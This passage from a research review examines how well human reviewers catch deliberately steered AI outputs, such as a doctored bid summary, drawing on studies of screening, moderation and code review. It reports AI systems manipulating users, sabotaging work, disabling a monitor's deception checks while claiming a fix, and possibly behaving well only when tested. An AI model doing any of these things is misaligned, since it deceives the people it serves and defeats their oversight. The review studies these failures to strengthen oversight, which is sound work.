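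Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were getting used to approving. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have approved more while inspecting as closely as before, and they take the fall in comments as a sign of less inspection. But the fall in comments is weak evidence, because reviewers who find nothing to object to have little to comment on. More approvals will therefore tend to bring fewer comments, however closely people read. The agents also received updates during the year, and if their code improved, careful reviewers would have approved more of it and commented less. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality, and without one, nobody can tell whether the reviewers became less careful or the agents improved.

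The median time from a pull request's creation to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Most of that time is probably waiting, which fits a growing backlog. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also finds that approval rises with a reviewer's experience, after allowing for the size of the change, but it appears to draw on the same reviews and so adds little independent support.

In another study of public projects, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that over half of the agent-written changes accepted in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen toward the 14% that is normal for human-written changes. Agarwal and colleagues see a conflict with the findings of Yu and colleagues, but both trends could be real. More changes may now get a human review, while each regular reviewer has become quicker to approve.

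The trend in Agarwal and colleagues' data also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent, while 21.5% of human-written changes had similarly non-independent review. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. For steering, it would be safer not to count these developers, because nearly all the developers in the sabotage experiment missed what their own agent was doing.

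The same researchers analyzed 3,100 blog posts and forum threads about code review. Practitioners often wrote that they skim when their workload is heavy, and one warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". These accounts are opinions, and a language model did the first round of sorting, but the accounts match what the theory of attention would predict.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers put more effort into agents' code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 established projects and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on agent-written code than on human-written code. However, only 2.3% of the conversations involved a person reviewing an agent's code. This kind of data also omits the changes that people approved without comment, which are the main worry.

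Automated review hasn't removed the pressure on people either. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) found in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* that when GitHub introduced an AI reviewer in 2025, the volunteers and staff who maintain projects at first faced a sharp rise in submissions and review work. Human contributions later declined, but those from bots stayed high and took longer to review. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI reviewers had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't.

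### What reviewers find out afterward

The three jobs differ in how quickly a mistake comes back to the person who made it:

| | Content moderator | Baggage screener | Code reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | often 15 to 20 seconds | about 6 seconds | reviewer's choice |
| How a false alarm comes to light | the post's owner complains | a hand search finds nothing | the author objects |
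| How a miss comes to light | another user complains | a covert test, or an attack | the program fails and someone traces the cause |

In content moderation, baggage screening and code review, reviewers learn of false alarms sooner and more reliably than misses. A screener who rejects a bag over a hairdryer can learn of the mistake within minutes, but one who clears a bag containing a weapon may never find out.

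Code reviewers have the best chance of discovering the truth, since they can run the code as often as they like. A reviewer of the bid summary has a worse chance because, although the bids stay on file, there is no failing program to prompt anyone to open them, and the higher price in the third year may look like ordinary inflation.

None of these field studies measured how detection changes with volume. He and colleagues had excellent data on volume but no known flaws against which to measure detection. The airport investigators knew what they had hidden but published nothing about how busy the screeners were. The claim that working reviewers miss more under a heavier workload therefore rests on experiments, including Anthropic's study of approval prompts, and on signs of shallower review in the field.

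An organization could estimate how much its reviewers miss by rechecking a random sample of what they approved. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) works through this idea for stadium security. Suppose guards catch 70% of banned items, and a second, perfect search covers a random tenth of the people they let through. If spectators bring 20 or 30 banned items to an event, the second search will find fewer than one on average, far too few to estimate a detection rate.

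Rechecking is more likely to find missed outputs in a busy AI review queue, provided steering isn't too rare. For the reviewer who sees 2,000 outputs a day and misses 12 of the 20 steered ones, rechecking a tenth of the approved outputs would uncover about one missed output a day, or about 24 in a working month, if the second check were perfect. That would take some 190 thorough checks a day, or 16 hours of work at five minutes each. If only one output in 10,000 were steered, the same effort would uncover one about every four months. The second check would also have to start from the source documents, not the approved summaries.

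## Experiments that change how a single reviewer works

An organization whose reviewers miss too much can change how each of them works, for example by having them decide before they see the AI's answer, giving them evidence to check, making flagging easier, or offering rewards, breaks and training. Researchers have tested versions of these remedies, but mostly on unintentional errors and often in tasks very unlike document review. The most useful remedies raise d′, the reviewer's ability to tell bad outputs from good ones, because merely lowering the criterion for flagging adds false alarms along with catches.

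### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A *cognitive forcing* step is a feature of a screen or procedure that makes people think before they accept an answer. Clinicians already used checklists and diagnostic time-outs this way before Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the idea on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 online workers to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but in a quarter of cases the suggestion was for the wrong ingredient. Some workers had to choose before they saw the suggestion and could then change their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button.

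When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing step picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. People with no AI were right 49% of the time, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The three forcing designs worked about equally well.

Across all meals, though, accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) and without it (56%). Since the AI was right three quarters of the time, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right, though that loss could be chance. If it is real, it matters a lot when bad outputs are rare. With one bad output in a hundred, losing five points on the good ones would outweigh gaining 19 on the bad one, unless a miss did at least 26 times as much harm as an error on a good output.

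People also rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who liked a design most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. The benefit was clearer for people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct replacements rose from 2% to 11% in this group, and from 3% to 6% among everyone else.

Later summaries differ on whether forcing improves appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists forcing as a positive influence. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), forcing makes people follow wrong advice less but does not improve appropriate reliance. The second description fits the meal experiment better.

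The effect of the step also depends on what it asks people to think about. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, and they added no mental load. Questions about what would happen if a step changed reduced it less, although users thought they were more helpful. Combining both kinds may have been worse than using one. An organization that chooses its review screen based on reviewers' preferences could easily pick a less effective one.

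A question such as "What does this comparison assume about the second and third years?" might help the manager with the bid summary notice the missing price clause. To decide first, the manager would have to read the bids, and even that might not help. In the mammography experiment, the altered ratings misled radiologists who judged first almost as often as those who saw the rating first.

### A forcing step tested on steering

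In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a forcing step on deliberately steered conversations. They asked 150 American adults to use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten preset points, the chatbot used a manipulative technique, such as flattery or a claim to have personal memories. In one case it called a hotel "a boutique gem" and described a cheaper, better-rated alternative in a single plain sentence. Participants could check both hotels on Google.

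A second AI system monitored the conversation. When it detected manipulation, it showed some participants a warning in the form of a barking cartoon dog. Some could dismiss it, while others had to write a reply before continuing. Two other groups got no warnings but read a briefing about manipulation techniques beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. Each group had 30 people.

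| | Followed the steered suggestion | Flagged a steered message |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning with a required reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

The researchers had predicted that the required reply would work best, but only the dismissable warning made a statistically clear difference from no help. With that warning, 13% of people chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of those without help. The required reply did nine points worse than the dismissable warning. That gap could be chance in groups this small, but there is no sign that requiring a reply added anything. People could write anything, at any length, so they may have typed a few words just to make the dog go away.

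The warnings also appeared on messages where the researchers had planned no manipulation. Participants in the two warning groups got about 13 warnings each, and roughly four were on such messages. The results on whether people followed suggestions cover only the steered ones, so we don't know whether the warnings also made people reject good advice.

The flagging results are more discouraging for anyone who relies on reviewers to report steering. Four in five participants flagged no steered messages, and no group flagged more than about one in nine of them. Participants who resisted a suggestion often didn't flag it. Flagging was optional and their task was to plan a trip, so people employed as reviewers would presumably flag more.

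### Explanations and the cost of checking

An explanation gives a reviewer something to check, but it also makes an answer look better supported. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) measured both effects with 308 adults. Participants answered factual questions that few people know the answer to, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The AI answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

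| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 32.8% | 53 seconds |
| With explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | 63 seconds |
| With sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 83 seconds |
| With both | 23.1% | 20.1% | 86 seconds |

Explanations made people reject fewer answers, both right and wrong, as they would if their criterion had risen. Sources made them reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones, which improved d′. Without sources, people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the gain on wrong answers. With sources alone, people still accepted 68% of the wrong answers, and they opened a link for only about 28% of them.

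In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves. An explanation doesn't help if checking it takes as long as doing the task. Ziadeh and Knoche's survey describes many contradictory results on explanations, and differences in checking effort could account for some of them.

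Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five maze experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find the real exit among four, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. In small and medium mazes, drawing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In large mazes, which were hard to solve alone, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help, because following them took too much effort. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong exit.

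However, these explanations showed exactly where the AI had gone wrong, which a steered explanation would not. The factual questions are somewhat closer to steering, because the researchers asked a language model to explain why the wrong answer was right. But the links led to real and mostly accurate pages that could contradict the answer. Three of the 12 wrong explanations also contradicted themselves, and people did better on those three. One, for example, gave population figures that put about half of South Americans in Brazil.

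In the bid example, a table of each supplier's yearly prices, with links to the relevant pages of the bids, would let the manager spot the increase within seconds, provided the tampered-with assistant didn't fill in the table.

### When reporting an error takes effort

Reviewers also flag less when flagging creates work for them. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by AI, and judged whether the figure was correct. Half of the workers also had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong.

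The analysis covers the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. People who had to type a correction marked fewer figures as wrong. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but this difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. Because only three of the seven figures were correct, the false alarm rate must have fallen by about five points or more to raise accuracy by two points. Some people may have looked for a better number, failed to find one and dropped their objection.

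A company that judged review forms by accuracy would therefore prefer the form that catches fewer errors.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the outputs and another correct them. Reviewers could then flag a summary with one click and leave the explanation to a colleague. More flags would mean more follow-up, but this extra work would no longer affect the reviewer's decision, because someone else would do it.

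The errors imitated common mistakes by language models rather than deliberate steering, but the results suggest which types of error a steerer would choose. People caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules for which figures count, such as the rule that emissions must cover the whole company. A misleading figure of that kind appears in the source exactly as quoted, like supplier A's first-year price.

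### Bursts of bad items, rewards and being watched

If people miss rare targets partly because they have stopped expecting them, an organization could try to change their expectations. According to Peltier and Becker, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare objects, including working in pairs. The only one that raised detection gave people 40 searches with common targets, and feedback on each, before every 200 searches with rare targets and no feedback. False alarms rose too, so this method seems to have lowered people's criterion for reporting a target without improving their sensitivity. Another team got a similar result by falsely telling people that they had missed a target in 20% of the searches where they had correctly reported none.

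The reviewer in the earlier example has a d′ of 1.5, a criterion of 1 and 20 steered outputs in a day's 2,000. If bursts lowered the criterion to 0.5, the reviewer would catch 12 steered outputs instead of 8. False alarms would rise from 79 to 209, which would add about 11 hours of follow-up. Ten bursts would also add 400 practice items to the day, and someone would have to write convincing steered outputs for them.

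Rewarding people more for finding rare targets has had mixed results. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023), people looked for three kinds of object that appeared at different rates. When the rarer ones earned more, people found them faster and missed fewer than when all three earned the same, but they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Earlier experiments on rewards had conflicting results, as did the two on AI advice. In the maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Beck and colleagues offered 75 pence to the most accurate tenth of their workers and found no benefit. The obvious difference is that the maze bonus rewarded every correct answer, while most of Beck's workers could expect no bonus.

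Paying reviewers for correct answers also requires somebody to know which answers are correct. An employer can't reward a reviewer for catching steering that nobody has confirmed, and paying for every flag would encourage false alarms.

Being watched has a small effect. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* (Miyazaki, 2015), 100 students searched for tools among other objects, once with cameras recording them and once without. When 2% of the pictures contained a tool, students missed 30.7% of the tools on camera and 33.4% off camera. The overall effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and false alarms didn't rise significantly. For the reviewer with 20 steered outputs a day, a gain of that size would mean one more catch every two days.

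People can make worse use of AI advice when they are being observed. In the experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people who were concerned about how others saw them followed an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, and their performance fell by 2.7 points. They knew the advice was right 85% of the time, but they were replacing it with their own answers, which were right about 25% of the time. A reviewer who wants to look independent may likewise reject good outputs.

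### Breaks and minimum viewing times

The best evidence for breaks comes from watching tasks. Mackworth's clock watchers recovered fully after half an hour away, and the students who watched flashing ovals did better after less than two minutes of rest. But breaks don't stop people from missing rare targets. Miyazaki prompted students to take a break after every 100 searches, and they still missed about a third of the tools when tools were rare, compared with about 6% when half the pictures contained one.

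The evidence on fatigue in reading tasks is indirect. Beck and colleagues point out that ten tables may have been too few for fatigue to show. A company could test this on its own reviewers by giving randomly chosen teams shorter shifts and rechecking a sample of what they approved. But alternating half an hour of work with half an hour of rest would halve the number of outputs each person reviews.

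Another possible remedy is a minimum viewing time, but forcing people to respond more slowly in searches for rare targets did not improve detection. People who spent longer searching for a rare letter T did find it far more often, probably because they kept looking, which a timer can't make anyone do. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, slower workers missed fewer errors once the analysis allowed for other differences, but they also raised more false alarms. They chose their own pace, so this doesn't show what effect a timer would have.

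The 30-second wait in the meal experiment helped, perhaps because people had the picture in front of them and could work on their own answer. The manager would have little to work on during a 30-second wait with only a bid summary in view and the bids in another folder. The wait would also be impossible at a moderator's pace, because 2,000 outputs at 30 seconds each take almost 17 hours.

### Training and general warnings

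Training and warnings are cheap, but they have often failed on their own. Doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed tampered recommendations, "Sponsored" labels barely changed what shoppers chose, and people who knew a writing assistant was biased shifted their opinions anyway. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical studies in which steps that forced doctors to think analytically while making a decision improved diagnosis more than teaching them about bias did.

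The two briefings in the chatbot experiment did somewhat better. Each reduced the share of steered suggestions that people followed by about 12 percentage points. Neither difference was statistically significant alone, but the nearly identical results in the two groups make a real effect fairly likely. The conversations began right after the briefing and took around half an hour, so nobody knows whether the effect would last if a reviewer didn't see a steered output until three weeks later.

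Recognizing manipulation is also a different skill from judging accuracy. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 7,286 people in which teaching participants to spot emotional manipulation made them better at identifying it. The training helped them tell true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

People get used to warnings that appear during the work, though varying how the warnings look slows this down. People also disregard warnings more when they interrupt another task, so a coding agent could hold its less urgent warnings until the developer pauses. Even a specific warning can fail, as it did for the developers who accepted malicious code that a monitor had pointed out.

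Practice with feedback seems more promising than general advice, at least when the target is visible. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite several studies in which training and regular assessment made professional searchers better at finding rare items. Before reviewers could practice on steered text, someone would have to build a set of realistic examples with known answers.

Choosing reviewers carefully may help as much as training them. Peltier and Becker found that five short measures, including working memory and performance with common targets, explained more than half of the variation in how well students found rare targets. Students who did well on these measures found more targets without raising more false alarms. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who had expressed more skepticism about AI a week earlier missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also raised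 more false alarms. A company that recruits reviewers from its most enthusiastic AI users may therefore be choosing people who miss more errors.

### How the remedies rank

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they help a reviewer catch more. Making outputs easier to check comes first because it is the only remedy that clearly improved people's ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. Making them easier to flag comes second because Beck and colleagues' experiment was large, although easier flagging works by making reviewers more willing to flag any answer, right or wrong. Breaks would rank higher if the job were watching a dial rather than reviewing AI outputs.

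| | Effect | Main cost | Tested on steering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evidence that is quick to check | More errors caught, fewer false alarms | Up to 30 seconds per answer | Partly |
| 2. Easier flagging | More errors caught, more false alarms | Follow-up work | No |
| 3. Forcing steps | Fewer wrong answers accepted in some experiments | Time and complexity | Yes, no clear benefit |
| 4. Warnings during the task | Less steering followed in one small experiment | False warnings, habituation | Yes |
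| 5. Bursts of common targets | More targets found, more false alarms | A fifth more items | No |
| 6. Rewards | Mixed | Someone must know the answers | No |
| 7. Breaks | Better watching, unknown for reading | Fewer items reviewed | No |
| 8. General training and briefings | Small or none when used alone | Little | Yes |
| 9. Being watched | Very small | Some good advice rejected | No |

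## Experiments that add a second reviewer, test items or AI help

A single reviewer has blind spots even with a well-designed review screen. An organization can add a second reviewer who may not share them, plant known errors to find out how many the reviewer misses, or have an AI system help with the checking. Much of the evidence on second reviewers and planted errors comes from breast screening and airport security, where people search images rather than read text.

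### A second reader in breast screening

Two radiologists read each mammogram in most European screening programs, while in the United States usually only one does. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) measured what the second radiologist added in 99,013 Dutch screenings. Neither radiologist knew the other's verdict, and the program recalled every woman either of them flagged.

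| | First reader alone | Both readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled for tests | 2,928 | 3,540 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 698 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 2,312 | 2,842 |

The second reader found 82 more cancers, a gain of 13%, and raised 530 more false alarms. Each extra cancer found took about 1,200 extra readings. Coolen and colleagues think this is worthwhile, partly because radiologists account for less than a tenth of the cost of a screening. In a company that reviews AI outputs, the reviewers' time may be most of the cost.

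These figures also show roughly how much two readers' misses overlap. If we include cancers that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, the first reader caught 71% of all the cancers and missed 250. The second reader caught 82 of those 250, or 33%, but should have caught about 71% of them if the two readers' misses were independent. The correlation between their misses, ρ, is about 0.5.

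But many of those 250 cancers may not have been visible yet. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites reviews in which people who knew about the cancer could see it on the earlier mammogram in 20–25% of the cases diagnosed between screenings. If we count only that share, the second reader caught about two thirds of what the first missed, and ρ falls to about 0.2. The same uncertainty would arise with AI summaries. When two reviewers both miss an omitted price clause, they may share a bad habit, or the summary may have contained no sign of the omission.

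The gain also depends on who the second reader is. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, pairing eight radiologists and having them discuss disagreements raised the average detection rate from 63.9% to 68.6%. Two breast imaging specialists found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader detected. Double reading may therefore help partly by raising the chance that a skilled reader sees the image.

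### Settling disagreements

When only one of two radiologists wants to recall a woman, many breast screening programs have a third radiologist decide or have the readers discuss the case. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, this step reduces recalls with very little loss of detection. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, reviewed two years of these discussions at one unit in Northern Ireland. Radiologists had disagreed about 815 women. After discussion, the unit recalled 312 of them, 40 of whom had cancer. The other 503 avoided further tests.

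An overruled flag can still point to a real problem. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer* cites two studies in which women whom a reader had flagged but a meeting had cleared were more likely to develop cancer before the next screening than women neither reader had flagged. A company could keep a record of overruled flags for the same reason. One complaint that a summary seems kind to supplier A is easy to dismiss, but six from different reviewers would be hard to ignore.

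In online moderation, one person usually decides alone, because a panel for every post would take too much time. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for the discussion site Reddit that picks out the cases most in need of a panel. A model trained on past decisions predicts how each moderator would vote. The researchers simulated panels using comments that five people had already rated for toxicity. The rule that worked best sent a comment to a panel when the first person's decision conflicted with the predicted majority. Panels on just over 30% of comments then produced nearly the same decisions as panels on all of them. When the researchers repeated the simulation with a real Reddit rule against rudeness, about 60% of comments needed a panel to get a similar result.

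Choosing the comments most likely to split the raters improved consistency only slightly. When raters are about evenly divided, another rater is almost as likely to side with the minority as with the majority.

*Venire* measures agreement with the majority, which can be wrong. If a steered summary fools every manager, a model trained on their decisions will predict unanimous approval and won't refer the summary to a panel. The pooled research audits are better evidence that several people catch more steering than one, because the flaws in the audited research were known.

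### When a colleague's check lowers effort

People may try less hard when they know a colleague will check the same item, which psychologists call *social loafing*. The colleague may catch what they miss, nobody may be able to tell who missed an error, and repeating a good colleague's work feels pointless. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes an experiment on checking documents for errors. When a highly reliable person had already checked the document, the second person spent less time on it and missed more errors. This didn't happen when the first checker was less reliable. In a simulated chemical plant, two people on duty together verified no more of the automation's decisions in total than one person did alone.

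Cymek's own experiments used images that imitated mammograms, with a letter E hidden in a tenth of them. In the first, partners couldn't see each other's results and showed no sign of loafing. People working alone found 40% of the letters and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent searchers.

In the second experiment, later inspectors saw marks supposedly made by a partner, which Cymek had scripted to make the partner seem very reliable. Later inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 7.6 for people working alone and 8.9 for those who went first. Only the gap between the earlier and later inspectors was statistically significant, so it may be due as much to extra effort by those who went first, who knew a partner would see their marks, as to loafing by those who went later. The scripted partner marked nothing in the final quarter of the images,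 where later inspectors found 3.1 of the 9 letters, about the same as people working alone.

The drop in effort was much clearer in earlier experiments where the second checker had other tasks to do at the same time, as most developers and managers do. Hiding the first verdict from the second checker is an easy precaution. In those experiments, people who couldn't see their partner's results didn't reduce their effort. In breast screening, readers who can't see each other's verdicts find more cancers, though they also recall more women for further tests.

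### False threats in airport scans

Many airports plant test items in their screeners' ordinary work. *Threat image projection* inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag. The screener responds as usual and gets feedback, and the airport records the share of projected threats that each screener finds. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners whose share is too low and require them to pass a test before returning to work.

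The airport therefore gets a detection rate from everyday work, which the field studies of content moderation and code review couldn't provide. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average rate of 88% at a European airport, compared with about 5% in the American covert tests. Those tests covered whole checkpoints, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a good reason to ask how hard the projected threats are to spot.

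Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the doctored scans. After adjusting for how the scans had been chosen, 34% looked unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others lay where no attacker would leave them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected into bags. The researchers conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find. It is more useful for comparing screeners, since those who find more projected threats also do better on a certification test.

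### Test items against a second reader

Test items might also keep reviewers alert by making bad items less rare. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether a second reader's time would be better used this way than on searching every image again. In one condition, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image and two others checked whatever that person flagged. The time saved went into extra images that always contained a target and came with feedback, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants knew about the extra images, because a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists.

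When the target was a letter T, the extra images probably helped people find more targets, and there was weak evidence of a higher d′. The second experiment used blurred discs that looked more like tumors. People again seemed to find more targets, but false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%, and d′ was no better than with double screening. Chen and Howe advised against trying the method in a clinic.

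Most participants were students, and only seven pairs did the double screening, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest benefit. Two earlier studies, of specialists who read cervical smears and of newly trained airport screeners, found a higher d′ after bursts of common targets. A tie with double screening would still be a fairly good result for an organization that reviews AI outputs, because one searcher with test items did about as well as two without them. The organization could also use the test items to measure a detection rate.

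### Planting steered text

To adapt the method to text, an organization would start with outputs that experts have checked against their sources. It would rewrite a few of them to favor a wrong result and slip these into the queue at unpredictable times. The review system would record whether the reviewer flagged each one, then withdraw it before anybody acted on it. The false alarm rate would be the share of unaltered checked outputs that reviewers flagged.

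Suppose a reviewer handles 40,000 outputs a month, 50 of which are test items, and flags 20 of the 50. The estimated detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 54%. Ten such reviewers with 50 items each would narrow the interval to between 36% and 44%, provided the 500 items differ from one another. If they are variations on ten ideas, the estimate applies only to those ten ideas.

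Fifty test items in 40,000 barely change how rare bad outputs are, so an organization can use them to measure reviewers' normal alertness. If 44% of items contained targets, reviewers would flag more, and the resulting rate wouldn't apply on an ordinary day. An organization therefore can't use the same proportion of test items both to measure normal alertness and to raise it. It also has to keep reviewers from recognizing the test items. If one person writes all the steered summaries, reviewers may learn that person's style, as some screeners learned to recognize a badly projected image of a gun.

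A more basic limit is that test items measure detection only of the kinds of steering that someone thought to plant. Imagine that reviewers catch 80% of summaries with slanted wording but only 10% of those that leave out an important fact. If 90% of the test items have slanted wording and the rest leave out a fact, the measured detection rate is 73%. But a supplier who has the price clause left out of a summary would be caught only 10% of the time. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of steering and focusing on the lowest would be safer, though an attacker may still use a kind that wasn't tested.

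### AI critics

An AI critic reads the output along with the reviewer and points out possible errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* describes a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained in 2024 to do this for computer code. The critic learned partly from subtle bugs that contractors had deliberately inserted into code written by ChatGPT and then explained. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

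Humans mostly helped by weeding out false alarms. By 2026 even this benefit had become doubtful for hard material, because the research auditors identified fewer of the serious flaws than the AI reports they were given did.

### Help in judging a model that is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested simpler kinds of help with older OpenAI models. Participants answered difficult questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. Its actual accuracy was about three quarters.

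In the first study, 192 people made a guess, discussed the question with the model and then answered again, taking about seven minutes per question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answer every time. Half of them had also read arguments by the model for both possible answers. Reading the arguments didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it helped when the model's original answer was wrong.

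Recchia and colleagues looked at 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model had originally been wrong. In 20, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, people drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from what the model told them, or did both. A steered model could avoid contradicting itself, as the model in the experiment by Wen and colleagues learned to do.

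The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each saw GPT-4's answers and reasoning for 48 questions and researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also got a list of points to check, written by the same model. Participants scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. Ten other people who never saw the AI's answers also scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the AI's answers don't seem to have added much to ordinary research.

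The research also made participants more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong and even when they earned $15 for each correct answer. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people treated support for any claim in the answer as support for its conclusion.

This habit would be a problem with the supplier bid summary. A manager who checks its claims one by one will find them all true and trust the summary more, but still not know about A's price increases.

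The help in these studies was fairly weak. Experts thought only about 40% of the points on the AI's lists were likely to help a layperson, so a better critic might help more. But Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and concluded that its participants probably did well partly because they knew things the model didn't. Reviewers will have less of that advantage as models improve.

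### An audit that caught three saboteurs

One person working with an AI system did catch sabotaging models in an experiment at Anthropic. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes three models that the company trained to sabotage its own work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. An automated auditing agent tested these models and two harmless ones in about 2,100 conversations. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

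He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models. Coin flips would get all five right once in 32 tries, but he also had direct evidence. One saboteur was supposed to repair a crashing program that monitored AI outputs, but it disabled the parts that looked for deception and reported the program fixed.

The agent's overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteur models. It had usually flagged the individual incriminating conversations, but they did not stand out in the averages because all five models, including the harmless ones, often behaved oddly. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

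This was a much easier job than reviewing a single output, such as one bid summary, where a manager has only one chance to notice a problem. If a model commits open sabotage in 1% of 2,100 conversations, there are 21 examples to find, and a reviewer with only a one-in-seven chance of recognizing each one would still have a 96% chance of noticing at least one.

The saboteurs also didn't try to hide, and some stated in their reasoning that they wanted to harm the company. Treutlein and colleagues expect models whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch. An auditor might have to compare average performance across many tasks, which their auditing agents haven't yet done well. A model might also avoid sabotage whenever it suspects it is being tested.

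### Sending people fewer, riskier items

Bowman read only a small part of the material because the agent had sorted it for him. Such sorting, or *triage*, gives a reviewer more time per item and makes bad items a larger share of what the reviewer reads.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, give an idea of how this affects reviewers. Three radiologists, working in pairs, read 758 old mammograms without knowing that half showed women with cancer. They recalled 81% of the women with cancer, while the original screening radiologists had recalled 61%. False alarms rose from 2% to 33%. In signal detection terms, the criterion dropped from about 0.9 to −0.2, and d′ fell from 2.4 to 1.3. Some of the difference probably had other causes, since the later radiologists couldn't consult earlier mammograms or medical histories.

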